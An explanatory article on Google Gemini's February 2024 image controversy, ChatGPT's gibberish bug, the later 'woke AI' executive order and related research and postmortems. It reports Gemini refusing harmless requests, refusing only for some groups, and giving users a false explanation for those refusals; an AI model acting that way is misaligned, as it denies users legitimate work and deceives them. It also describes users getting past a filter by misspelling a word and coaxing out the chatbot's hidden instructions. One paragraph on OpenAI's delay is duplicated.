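# "AI #52: Oops": the Gemini image controversy and the ChatGPT gibberish bug of February 2024

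## What happened in the week of "AI #52: Oops"?

"AI #52: Oops" is the 22 February 2024 issue of a weekly roundup of AI news by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. The title refers to two product failures that came to light on the same Tuesday. Gemini, Google's chatbot, drew historical figures with the wrong race or sex and refused many requests for pictures of white people, until Google stopped it from drawing people. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, wrote nonsense for some hours because of a software bug. Mowshowitz thought both failures did little harm and were warnings about how AI companies test and release their products.

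Mowshowitz, who signs his posts "Zvi", writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast episode *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, introduced him as someone who had spent as much time as anyone in the world following AI's progress in detail. In each issue, Mowshowitz gathers the week's product releases, research, draft laws and online arguments, quotes people at length and adds his own opinion. He believes advanced AI could kill everyone and considers even comic product failures with that in mind.

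*AI #52: Oops* came out on Thursday 22 February 2024, based on the series' weekly schedule. *AI #50* (2024) came out two weeks earlier, on 8 February, and counting back one issue a week from *AI #189*, of 8 October 2026, gives the same date for #52. The contents also fit this date, since Mowshowitz already knew that Google had decided to stop Gemini drawing people, which it announced that morning.

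### The issue

Mowshowitz opened by praising new models from Google and OpenAI. Google had announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and he thought people were underrating it. OpenAI had shown Sora, which makes video from a written description. He found it technically impressive but doubted that people would have much use for it yet. He then added that "mistakes were made" at both companies.

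He gave the ChatGPT bug much more space than the Gemini pictures. The bug has a full section, "GPT-4 Goes Crazy", named after the language model behind the chatbot, with users' examples, engineers' guesses and OpenAI's published account of the cause. The Gemini pictures have one paragraph in the introduction and a link to a companion post, "The Gemini Incident", which he originally titled "Gemini Has a Problem". Most of his argument about Gemini is in that post and in a longer sequel the following week.

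Mowshowitz also discussed a ruling that Air Canada must honor a refund policy its chatbot had invented. The chatbot had told a customer to buy a full-fare ticket and claim the bereavement discount later, which contradicted the airline's website. Mowshowitz agreed with the ruling but wondered whether a company would also have to keep an absurd promise that a customer had tricked its chatbot into making. Other topics in the issue included Gemma, a pair of small language models that Google had released for anyone to download, and Reddit's $60 million deal to sell its users' posts to Google as training data.

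### Chatbots, models and tuning

A chatbot is the product a person types into. It runs on a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token. The model writes its answers one token at a time. An image model is a separate program that turns a written description into a picture. When someone asked Google's chatbot for a picture in February 2024, the language model handled the conversation and an image model named Imagen 2 made the picture, as Tom's Guide described in *Forget ChatGPT and DALL-E*.

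The pictures that people blamed on "Gemini" came from Imagen 2, which worked from requests that the Gemini chatbot had passed along and often reworded. The name is confusing because Google used it for both the chatbot and the language model behind it. The chatbot was called Bard until 8 February, when Google renamed it Gemini, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024).

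A model that has just finished its main training rarely behaves the way a company wants its product to. Tuning is further training or instruction that shapes the model's behavior, for instance so that it declines to draw violent scenes. An evaluation is a set of tests that measures how a model or product behaves. For an image tool, testers might run several hundred requests and count how many pictures match the requests. In red-teaming, people try to make the system fail before the public does, for instance by misspelling a word to get past a filter, a trick that produced one of the most widely shared Gemini pictures.

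### From launch to apology

Google added image generation to the chatbot on 1 February, the date of its announcement for the Middle East and North Africa, *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024). The main announcement, *Bard's latest updates*, listed the safeguards: digital watermarks in the pictures, limits on violent, offensive and sexually explicit content, and filters against pictures of named people. None of them concerned historical accuracy.

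On Tuesday 20 February, nearly three weeks after the feature launched, a former Google employee wrote on X that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. Creative Bloq's *Google Gemini's diversity debacle is the weirdest AI incident yet* (2024) reproduced the post with its date. Fortune (2024) includes another user's post from the same day, with the comment "This is not good". Some early coverage, including Morris (2024), *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, puts the start of the controversy on Wednesday. The dates on the posts favor Mowshowitz's account, which puts it on Tuesday evening.

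ChatGPT began to fail that same Tuesday. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI posted a notice at 6:40 p.m. Eastern time saying it was investigating "unexpected responses". Users were sharing replies that drifted into Spanglish or trailed off into strings of unrelated words. According to OpenAI's incident log, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), engineers identified the problem seven minutes after the first notice, and service was back to normal at 2:14 a.m. Eastern on Wednesday (7:14 a.m. in the log, which runs five hours ahead). The incident therefore lasted about seven and a half hours from the first notice, well short of the "day" in Mowshowitz's introduction. Gizmodo gave the end as 11:14 a.m. Eastern, probably a slip for 11:14 p.m. Pacific, which is the same time as the log's. OpenAI published its postmortem on Wednesday evening and traced the gibberish to faulty calculations on some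 of its graphics processors.

Google made its first statement on Wednesday 21 February, admitting "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions". Google said it was "generally a good thing" that Gemini drew a wide range of people, because people around the world used it, but that the tool was "missing the mark here". Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, promised further tuning for historical subjects.

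A day later, on Thursday morning, Google paused Gemini's generation of all images of people and promised to re-release an improved version soon. A writer for Tom's Guide then asked for a Black Viking and got only a notice that Google was working on the feature (*Google Gemini temporarily halts AI-generated images of humans amid uproar*, 2024).

On Friday 23 February, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan apologized in a blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He blamed tuning that had failed to account for cases where showing a range of people made no sense, and a model that had become far more cautious than Google intended. The Associated Press called this a partial explanation.

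### The pictures and the refusals

The examples that spread fastest showed popes, American founders, Vikings and German soldiers from 1943 as people of color, or in some cases as women. A press report in the AI Incident Database (2024), an archive of AI failures, lists several. In his companion post, Mowshowitz insisted that the chatbot reliably produced such results from plain requests, without trickery.

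Journalists who tried Gemini got less consistent results. On 21 February, Robertson reported in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, an article for the technology site The Verge, that a request for the Founding Fathers produced group shots of almost exclusively white men. A request for a US senator from the 1800s produced what looked like Black and Native American women, although no woman served in the Senate until 1922. The chatbot would not draw a German soldier of 1943 for Robertson on a desktop computer, but a colleague using a phone got the same kind of racially mixed group that users had posted on X.

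The pictures of soldiers also took more effort to get than Mowshowitz's description suggests. The New York Times spoke to the user who posted them and reported, in an article reprinted by the Bangkok Post, that the chatbot first refused the request and produced the pictures only after the user misspelled "soldier" as "Solidier". Google may have caused some of the variation, since by Wednesday it was saying that it was already working on the problem. The basic fault is not in doubt, because Google admitted it.

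Gemini's refusals were harder to excuse than its pictures. A request for "an American woman" doesn't specify race, so a varied set of women is a reasonable answer, but a request for a white couple does specify it. Users told the Times that Gemini drew Chinese and Black couples on request but not white ones. Screenshots showed replies that it was "unable to generate images of people based on specific ethnicities and skin tones", which was false, given the couples it had just drawn. Mowshowitz objected to this false explanation more than to any picture, and described it as the chatbot lying to its users.

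### The reaction

Robertson found that right-wing accounts drove much of the early attention, and that some of them took the pictures as proof of a conspiracy against white people. Elon Musk, who owns X and runs a competing AI company, called both Gemini and OpenAI "woke" and "racist". The New York Post ran the story on its front page with the headline "History messin'", and House Republicans shared the cover with the caption "Joe Biden's America", according to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*.

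But the anger spread well beyond people who already wanted to criticize Google. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, told the company on X: "You straight up refuse to depict white people". Mowshowitz thought this significant because Thompson normally stays out of such quarrels. One person who posted the images of German soldiers defended the aim of showing diversity in certain cases and complained only that Gemini lacked nuance. Platformer was more sympathetic still. It argued that a chatbot usually has no information about who is asking, so showing a range of people makes the first response more likely to please the user. It also said the refusals looked more like a bug than a policy.

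The New York Times gave the story a different emphasis, with the headline "Google Chatbot's A.I. Images Put People of Color in Nazi-Era Uniforms". AllSides (2024), a site that rates the political lean of news coverage, preserved the headline. The article opened with worries about misinformation and AI's trouble with race. In his sequel, Mowshowitz wrote scornfully that Gemini had systematically declined to draw white people and the Times had turned this into a story about unfairness to people of color. His criticism fits the headline and opening better than the whole article, which goes on to report that Gemini refused to draw white couples and quotes Thompson's complaint.

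### Gemini's text answers and Alphabet's shares

After Google switched off Gemini's pictures of people, critics turned to its text. In a Stratechery essay, Thompson called the text "just as absurd" and gave examples of Gemini declining to help promote meat, write a brief about fossil fuels or sell a goldfish. In the most notorious exchange, a user asked whether Musk's memes or Adolf Hitler had done more harm to society, and Gemini did not choose either. The statistician Nate Silver got a similar answer when he tried the question. On 25 February he called on Google to shut Gemini down, saying it was months away from being ready.

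Mowshowitz collected dozens of such cases in his sequel but was fairly cautious about drawing conclusions from them. The same request might fail once and then succeed, and Google was patching the famous examples as they spread, so several no longer worked when he tried them. He also cited one numerical test of the chatbot's politics, which gave much milder results than the anecdotes, though he suspected that such tests miss a good deal. He put more weight on pairs of similar requests where Gemini fulfilled only one, since in his view refusing both would merely have made it useless. Gemini advised on earning money from the cryptocurrency Ethereum but not from Bitcoin, and it would argue that rights come from a social contract but not that they come from God.

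Fortune (2024) reported on 28 February that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had called the chatbot's biased responses "completely unacceptable" in a leaked letter to staff.

Reports of the fall in the share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company, differ mostly because they measure different periods. Infonomena's *Google's Woke A.I. Fiasco Exposes Deeper Infowarp*, a newsletter hostile to Google, reported a fall of 4% on Monday 26 February, nearly 6% by Wednesday and 8% by the following Monday. Fortune put the selloff at $90 billion. Mowshowitz found a drop of only 1.5% over the five days ending on 26 February. None of these figures separates the effect of the pictures from other influences on the stock. Mowshowitz concluded that investors did not think the affair was a very big deal, but added that they had been slow to react to AI news before.

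## Why did Gemini draw historical figures with the wrong race or sex?

Google's explanation implies that the company wanted Gemini to draw a wider range of people than an image model draws by default, but that its method took too little account of what the user asked for. Outsiders worked out most of the mechanism, and people still disagree about how much of the result Google wanted.

### The problem Google was trying to solve

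An image model learns from a huge collection of captioned pictures and tends to draw the most common version of whatever a user describes. If most of the doctors in the collection are men, it may draw men nearly every time, so the share of men in its pictures can be larger than in the profession. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of two recent image models, cites 2023 research by Bianchi and colleagues, who used prompts that named only an occupation or trait. The resulting pictures exaggerated existing differences between races and sexes, and explicitly asking for the opposite of the stereotype helped only a little.

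Mowshowitz had run into the same problem with DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image model. He wanted a slide showing a room of executives, half of them women, and gave up when he couldn't get the model to produce it. So he accepted that image models need some correction, but he complained that Google had corrected far too much, and in places where correction made no sense.

An inexpensive correction already existed in prompt rewriting, in which a chatbot changes or adds to a request before passing it to the image model. In July 2022 OpenAI began adding words such as "Black", "female" or "Asian" to users' requests without showing users the added words, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. A company can add prompt rewriting to a finished product, whereas fixing the collection of training pictures is slow and expensive.

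### One request, step by step

If a user asks Gemini for "an auto mechanic", the language model treats this as a request for a picture and writes one or more fuller descriptions, filling in details the user left open, including race and sex. Imagen 2 then draws what each description specifies. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* compared the chatbot to a manager who reinterprets a request before passing it down.

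Varying race and sex does no harm when the user asks for a mechanic. A set showing an Asian man, a Black woman and a white man still consists of mechanics, which is all the user asked for. A request for "a pope" doesn't mention race or sex either, so a rule based only on missing details will vary both, even though every pope has been a man. The language model could have supplied that fact if asked in text. But an instruction to vary people in every picture applies regardless of what the model knows, and Imagen 2 draws a woman in papal robes because the description calls for one.

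A set of pictures is also more likely to contain an error than a single picture. Suppose Gemini draws four pictures per request and adds a descriptor to each, and half of the descriptors contradict the historical record. The chance that all four pictures are right is 0.5^4, or about 6%, so about 94% of sets contain at least one error. If only one descriptor in ten were wrong, about 34% of sets would still contain an error. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes the four pictures are independent. Still, ordinary users can run into this kind of error repeatedly even if it affects only a minority of pictures.

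### What Google confirmed and what outsiders inferred

In his apology, Raghavan confirmed that Google had tuned Gemini to show a variety of people. He wrote that someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want players of only one ethnicity, but that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that. The tuning made no exception for such requests. Over time, the model had also become too cautious, refusing harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

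The first cause explains the Black Vikings, and the second explains why Gemini refused requests, but neither explains why it refused for some groups and not others. According to Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures*, Gemini would not show pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but readily did so for Native Americans and Asians. A model that was merely too cautious about race should have refused all three requests. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to show any particular group, but he did not explain the difference. Mowshowitz approved of the intentions in Raghavan's post but called its account of the causes "highly disingenuous", partly because it did not explain how Google could have failed to notice the problem. He also pointed out that Google justified the variety by saying its users live all over the world,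 even though Gemini had his location and did not use it.

Raghavan never mentioned prompt rewriting, and "tuning" is too broad to confirm or rule it out. The evidence for rewriting comes from outside Google, and some of it is much stronger than the rest.

The best evidence is a trick that made the hidden words visible. Users ended a request with "with a sign that says", and when Gemini added its descriptors to the end, Imagen 2 drew them as the sign's text. In one commenter's example under Mowshowitz's companion post, a medieval English king ends up with a sign reading "black african". Anyone can fake a screenshot, but this evidence doesn't depend on the chatbot's description of itself.

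An alleged copy of Gemini's instructions depends on the chatbot's own account. A user on X claimed to have talked it into describing how it inserted terms such as "South Asian" and "non-binary". The report in the AI Incident Database judged this consistent with how such instructions usually work. However, a chatbot can invent plausible instructions as easily as it can repeat real ones, and Google has not confirmed the text. Mowshowitz also discussed a purported copy, with the caveat "if this is true".

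Pirate Wires' *Google's Culture of Fear* gives the most elaborate account. It says Gemini sent each picture request to a second, smaller language model whose only job was to rewrite requests to add diversity. Google had trained this smaller model on examples written by a third model, which followed a diversity "preamble" several pages long. The image model then checked the rewritten requests against ordinary safety rules. This would explain why the additions were so consistent, and it would mean that Google used both training and written instructions to produce them. Google has not confirmed this account either.

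### Did Google intend it?

Google called the pictures a mistake, and Raghavan wrote, "This wasn't what we intended." Many critics thought that Google had been content with Gemini's behavior until the public outcry. Block and Reingold (2024), in *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, quoted former employees who blamed a company culture that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) above excellence. Ben Thompson first thought that Google had been timid, and he repeated this view in Stratechery. Technology companies had long feared accusations of bias, and he could understand why that fear would affect pictures of imaginary scenes, but not pictures of actual history.

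Nobody disputes that Google meant to vary the people in everyday scenes, but people disagree about whether it also intended the historical pictures and the refusals. The German soldiers of 1943 are good evidence of a mistake, since a designer who wanted to flatter people of color would be unlikely to put them in Nazi-era uniforms. A rule applied without regard to context would produce that picture. On the other side, Mowshowitz noted that the outcome was very easy to predict, because a system that adds a request for diversity to every picture will also add it to pictures of popes. The one-sided refusals are even harder to explain as an accident. The former employees' testimony could explain why nobody at Google objected before the launch, but it doesn't show that anyone chose to have the Founding Fathers redrawn.

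Mowshowitz assumed that Google had not fully realized what the tool would produce, that it had also misjudged how people would react, and that its internal politics had made both errors more likely. This mixed explanation fits the evidence better than either of the simpler ones. He added that a deliberate choice would not have been reassuring, because a company that can control its model perfectly may still choose badly what to make it do.

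### The executive order on "woke AI"

The accusation became federal policy seventeen months later, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. Trump wrote in the order that "one major AI model" had changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings because it was "trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy".

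Trump did not name Gemini, but his description of the pictures matches it and is correct. His account of the cause goes further than the evidence. Google did tune for variety, and accuracy suffered, but "prioritize" implies that Google weighed the two and put variety first, whereas Raghavan said Google had failed to make an exception. If the outsiders are right about prompt rewriting, much of the fault also lay in the step before the image model, not in how Google trained that model. Trump's next example, "another AI model" that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people, closely resembles what Fox Business reported about Gemini, so he may well have counted one product twice.

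The order applies to language models that federal agencies buy, not to private use. These models must be truthful and "prioritize historical accuracy", and developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the neutrality rule by being open, for instance by disclosing its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model. If a vendor breaks the contract and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

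The White House budget office issued the detailed rules on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the memo known as M-26-04, told agencies to demand at least four things from vendors:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary document about the model, the system or its data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles

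Agencies may ask for more, including system prompts, content filters and the results of tests on pairs of politically opposed requests. Mowshowitz relied on the same kind of paired comparison to judge Gemini's text answers.

The minimum list might not cover a rule like the one outsiders attributed to Gemini, since only the optional part covers system prompts. The order also defines a language model as one that produces text, which would exclude Imagen 2. Vought asked agencies to use the guidance for image tools only "where practicable". The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them. It lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it.

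Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Energy Department issued its instructions, *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (DOE, 2026), on 8 May. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, drafted a contract clause that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). One of their complaints was about the "unbiased AI principles". The final clause, effective 19 October, mostly drops that term and the ban on partisan judgments, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually, and must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. The government may also run its own tests for "unsolicited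 ideological content".

The Pentagon stayed closer to the original wording. On 20 October it sent its purchasing officials templates for applying the principles and reminded them that compliance was mandatory, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. So by late 2026, different parts of the government could present a vendor with noticeably different language.

### Proposed repairs

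Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who once co-led Google's ethics team, thought the system should work out whether the user wants real history or an imagined past, such as one with a female pope, and draw that. If a request is set in the present and leaves the details open, the system would use a default "dream world" chosen by its designers. It would refuse only harmful requests, such as those for deepfakes, and asking for a person of a particular race would not in itself count as harmful. Mowshowitz found this very reasonable but expected arguments over which dream world should be the default.

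His own proposal was for the system to first prepare the request without changes, then ask the language model how often a given trait would be expected in that situation, and adjust the pictures to match. This would add variety to pictures of a dog walker but not to those of a medieval pope. It takes one extra query, which he thought was little work compared with drawing the picture.

Mowshowitz guessed that he and one engineer could build a version in a day that worked about 99% of the time, if nobody tried hard to fool it. He called it "incredibly hard" to reach 99.99% without much extra computing and against users who were trying to fool it. Over a million requests, a 99% success rate means 10,000 failures, and 99.99% means 100. It is tolerable to produce 10,000 flawed historical portraits, but not 10,000 sexual images of children. Companies prevent those images by blocking many harmless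 requests as well.

### Tests of the trade-off

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much historical accuracy image models lose when given a blanket diversity instruction. Google had switched off Gemini's pictures of people, so they tested DALL-E 3 and an open model, Stable Diffusion 2.0, instead. They assembled 756 cases, each pairing a historical event with a group of participants, and used Wikipedia to help label the races or sexes involved. Two people checked a sample of the labels and found about 93% correct. The image models then drew each group with and without an added instruction to show diverse people, and a face classifier sorted the results into seven racial categories or two sexes.

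One of their scores is the share of groups that a picture correctly includes or leaves out, based on whether each group took part. The table gives this score for race in DALL-E 3's pictures under two wordings of the diversity instruction.

| What DALL-E 3 received | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| Diversity instruction | 56.6% | 56.4% |
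| Instruction, plus step-by-step reasoning by a language model | 64.8% | 62.9% |
| Instruction, plus facts a language model recalled | 66.1% | 60.9% |
| Instruction, plus facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 69.5% |

The instruction lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points, from four and a half correct categories out of seven in a typical picture to four. Wan and colleagues' main figure, an 11% drop in accuracy, also includes the results for sex, which are less reliable because one row of numbers is identical for both image models.

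Even with no diversity instruction (the first row), DALL-E 3 got about a third of the categories wrong. OpenAI's rewording of requests to DALL-E 3 might explain some of these errors, but Stable Diffusion scored almost the same. Adding facts from Wikipedia raised accuracy above the level with no instruction. Facts from a language model's memory, the closest test here to Mowshowitz's proposal, did so under only one of the two wordings. The best result is still far below 99%, though errors by the face classifier and in the labels account for some of the gap.

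Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-or-Fair*, proved that a trade-off of this kind is unavoidable under certain conditions. Take a set of questions with k possible answers each, and let a be the share that a model answers correctly. Score the variety of its answers from 0, when it always gives the same one, to 1, when it spreads them evenly. The variety score can then be no higher than

−[(1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1)) + a log a] / log k

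With four options, the limit is about 0.31 at 90% accuracy and zero at 100%. The proof applies only when the same questions are scored for both accuracy and variety, so it does not rule out a system that varies the people in its images of dog walkers and still depicts popes accurately. The paper's tests also used present-day American statistics, such as employment and crime rates, and included no history.

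In *Beyond Overcorrection*, Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) tested whether image models can vary race and sex when a prompt leaves them open and still get them right when it doesn't. They wrote 60 short prompts. Twenty left both traits open, such as "farmer", and the others fixed one of them, such as "pope" or "samurai". Most of the nine models tested, including Google's Imagen 3, the successor to Imagen 2, rarely inserted a wrong trait but showed too little variety on the open prompts. Adobe's Firefly showed more variety but also more wrong traits. The researchers then had a language model decide which traits each prompt left open and rewrote the prompts to match. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, this beat every other method they tried for both accuracy and variety. Outsiders had blamed prompt rewriting for Gemini's pictures, but in this test it worked best once it took account of context.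 *FairImagen* (2025), which presents another method for correcting bias, cites news coverage of Gemini in support of the same requirement.

Image models also get the past wrong without any push toward diversity. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025), in *Synthetic History*, generated 30,000 pictures with three open models from prompts of the form "a person listening to music in the 18th century". Some of the pictures showed people wearing headphones. For the worst model, automated checks flagged anachronisms in a quarter of the pictures set in the 1930s, although those checks agreed with human judges only 75% of the time. The models generally drew too many white people for the period, and one drew too many men even in scenes of cooking.

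"Too many" here means more than GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, estimated when the researchers asked it for the plausible mix of people for each activity and period. Mowshowitz wanted Gemini to use nearly the same question. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić checked the estimates where they could against published data on education, farming and work, and found an average error of less than five percentage points. They checked sex and continent but not race, for which they had no comparable historical figures.

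## Why did ChatGPT write gibberish?

ChatGPT wrote gibberish because OpenAI had changed the software that runs its language model, and the new software got the arithmetic wrong on some of its graphics processors (GPUs). This explanation comes from OpenAI's seven-sentence account. Outsiders have tried to work out the details it omits.

### What users saw

Some replies began normally and drifted into Spanglish or unrelated words. Others repeated one phrase until it filled the screen, as Gizmodo reported in *ChatGPT Went Berserk, Giving Nonsensical Responses All Night*. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) reproduced a reply that included the line "Please, share with there-forth combo desire!" Mowshowitz quoted a user who had only asked how mattresses in East Asia differ from those in the West, and another who had been getting Thai poetry.

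OpenAI identified the problem minutes after its first notice on Tuesday evening but did not explain it publicly until 8:02 p.m. Eastern on Wednesday, about 25 hours later. When Popular Science asked about the cause, the company referred the magazine to its status page. Most outside guesses date from this period.

OpenAI had identified the problem by 6:47 p.m. on Tuesday but did not explain it publicly for another 25 hours. When Popular Science asked about the cause, the company pointed to its status page. Outsiders made most of their guesses during those 25 hours.

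### How a language model picks a token

A language model handles each token as a number, and software turns the numbers back into text for the user. To continue a reply, the model takes in everything written so far and calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher score means a more suitable next token. The software then converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

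Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less random. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. The software then picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds that token to the text, and the model calculates new scores for the longer text.

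Suppose only three tokens are possible, with scores of 5, 3 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. At a temperature of 2, they are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The ranking stays the same, but the software picks the lowest-scoring token about once in eleven tries instead of once in sixty.

The danger is greater than the three-token example suggests, because a real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of them wrong at any given point. If one good token has a score of 20 and 100,000 bad ones each have a score of 0, the good token has a probability of 99.98% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, its probability falls to 18%, and the software will usually pick junk. Real scores are less extreme, but a modest error in them can still turn fluent text into nonsense.

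Even rare errors add up over a long reply. If each token has a 99.9% chance of being correct, and errors are independent, a 100-token passage has no errors about 90% of the time (0.999^100). If the chance falls to 95%, fewer than 1% of such passages have no errors. In practice, each error makes later ones more likely, because the model bases each token on the ones before it. This would explain why replies started well and got worse.

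Extra randomness doesn't explain the repeated phrases as well. Language models get stuck in loops more often when sampling is not random enough, so a higher temperature alone probably doesn't account for everything users saw.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI traced the fault to an "optimization to the user experience" that it introduced on 20 February. The bug was in the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. The model chose "slightly wrong numbers", and the resulting words made no sense. OpenAI added that inference kernels had produced incorrect results in certain GPU configurations.

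An inference kernel is a small program that does one part of a model's arithmetic, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, on a GPU while the model is answering. Engineers often rewrite kernels to make answers faster and cheaper. A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so several GPUs each do part of the calculation and combine their results. A kernel can therefore work correctly on one arrangement of GPUs and fail on another, for instance if it combines the parts incorrectly.

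"Slightly wrong numbers" could mean two things. The software may have chosen the right token and then recorded the wrong number for it. Tokens with neighboring numbers need not have related meanings, so even a small error could turn "ice" into an unrelated word. Or the kernels may have miscalculated the scores, and the software then sampled from distorted probabilities. The second reading fits the sentence about kernels better. It also fits a remark by Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who found it amazing that the model still wrote legible text and followed instructions despite a "sampling bug". Frequent errors in the recorded numbers would have made most of the text unreadable.

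OpenAI did not say what the optimization was for, which kernel failed, how many users got bad replies or why it had not caught the problem in testing. Mowshowitz wrote that ChatGPT broke down while "faced with record traffic", but OpenAI did not give traffic as a cause. Heavy demand could have pushed more requests onto the affected GPUs, though nobody has offered evidence that it did.

### The outside diagnoses

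Mowshowitz collected guesses from two AI researchers, Nora Belrose and David Dalrymple, who posts as "davidad". Both guessed before the postmortem came out, and Davidad made new guesses after reading it.

| Guess | How it turned out |
|---|---|
| Belrose: a "very stupid-in-retrospect bug" in the code for running or fine-tuning the model | Right about the code for running it. OpenAI gave too little detail to judge how stupid the bug was. |
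| Belrose: OpenAI might never reveal the cause | Mostly wrong. OpenAI gave a general cause a day later. |
| Davidad: the trained model was undamaged and only sampling had gone wrong | Borne out, if "sampling" includes calculating the probabilities. |
| Davidad: no single setting, such as temperature, was wrong, and components were interacting badly | Fits a kernel that failed only on certain GPUs. |
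| Davidad: a flipped sign made the software favor randomness instead of limiting it | Apparently wrong. Davidad dropped the idea after the postmortem. |
| Davidad: the timing of calculations running in parallel played a part | Nobody outside OpenAI can check this. |

Davidad also predicted that OpenAI would not disclose any problem with parallel calculations. It disclosed none, but it would also have disclosed none if there had been no such problem, so he gets no credit for the prediction.

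After the postmortem, Davidad guessed more specifically that GPT-4 had eight "experts", parts of the model that specialize in different inputs, and that OpenAI had started running each copy of it on eight GPUs instead of four. If the software divided the scores by the number of GPUs when it should have used the number of experts being combined, this change would have halved every score. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 would become 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, which gives the same probabilities as doubling the temperature. He had first guessed that OpenAI went from eight GPUs to four, but then noticed that this would make the output less random.

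He added that the software might treat a single GPU as a special case, so that the bug never appeared on the developers' own machines. This would explain why the bug appeared in "certain GPU configurations" and why testing missed it. The guess is plausible, but it does not explain the repeated phrases. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's design or this code, and outsiders still cannot test the guess.

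### Why the fault was not in the training

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that encode what it has learned. Running the model uses those weights to calculate an answer. The kernels do this calculation, so they can ruin an answer without changing the weights. If the weights had been damaged, the model should have failed on every GPU, and OpenAI would have had to restore an older copy or train it again. Instead, OpenAI changed the software and had ChatGPT working again overnight.

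Connor Leahy, who led the AI safety company Conjecture, instead told another user on X that language models do this sort of thing all the time, because they are "alien machine blobs wearing masks" and the mask easily slips. That may be a fair worry about language models in general, but it explains this incident poorly, because a miscalculated score would produce nonsense whatever the model was like underneath. Mowshowitz agreed that the gibberish had not come from training on human feedback, which he thought would have gone wrong in a very different way.

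Gemini's pictures came from the opposite kind of fault. Google's computers worked as Google had tuned and instructed them to, but the instructions were bad.

### Three faults in Claude, 2025

OpenAI's bug was so conspicuous that users reported it within hours. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had subtler faults in August and September 2025 and took weeks to find them. It published far more detail about them in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) than OpenAI had about its bug.

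The earliest fault sent some requests to the wrong servers. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for conversations of up to a million tokens. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across its servers, and the share peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got several bad answers in a row while others noticed nothing.

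On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some of its TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained obvious mistakes. This fault was the most like ChatGPT's of the three, but it was much milder.

The last fault involved the shortlist of tokens that Anthropic's software makes before sampling. The software normally adds tokens to the shortlist, most likely first, until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 99% or 99.9%. To save time, it used an approximate search for the most likely tokens, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones. But a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the search drop the most likely token. In the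 example with scores of 5, 3 and 1, losing the top token would raise the second one's probability from 12% to 88%.

Anthropic's engineers had seen a similar problem in December 2024, when the most likely token was occasionally dropped at a temperature of zero, and had added a workaround. They removed it in late August 2025, believing they had fixed the underlying cause, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. But the workaround had also been hiding the compiler bug. The same prompt could now succeed once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the bug's behavior. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact search and accepted a small loss of speed.

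Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had missed the decline users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad token in the middle of an answer may not change the result. Small faults are also hard to detect from a test score. On a test of 1,000 questions where a model usually gets 80% right, chance alone typically moves the score by more than a percentage point, which would hide a fault that ruined 0.8% of the answers.

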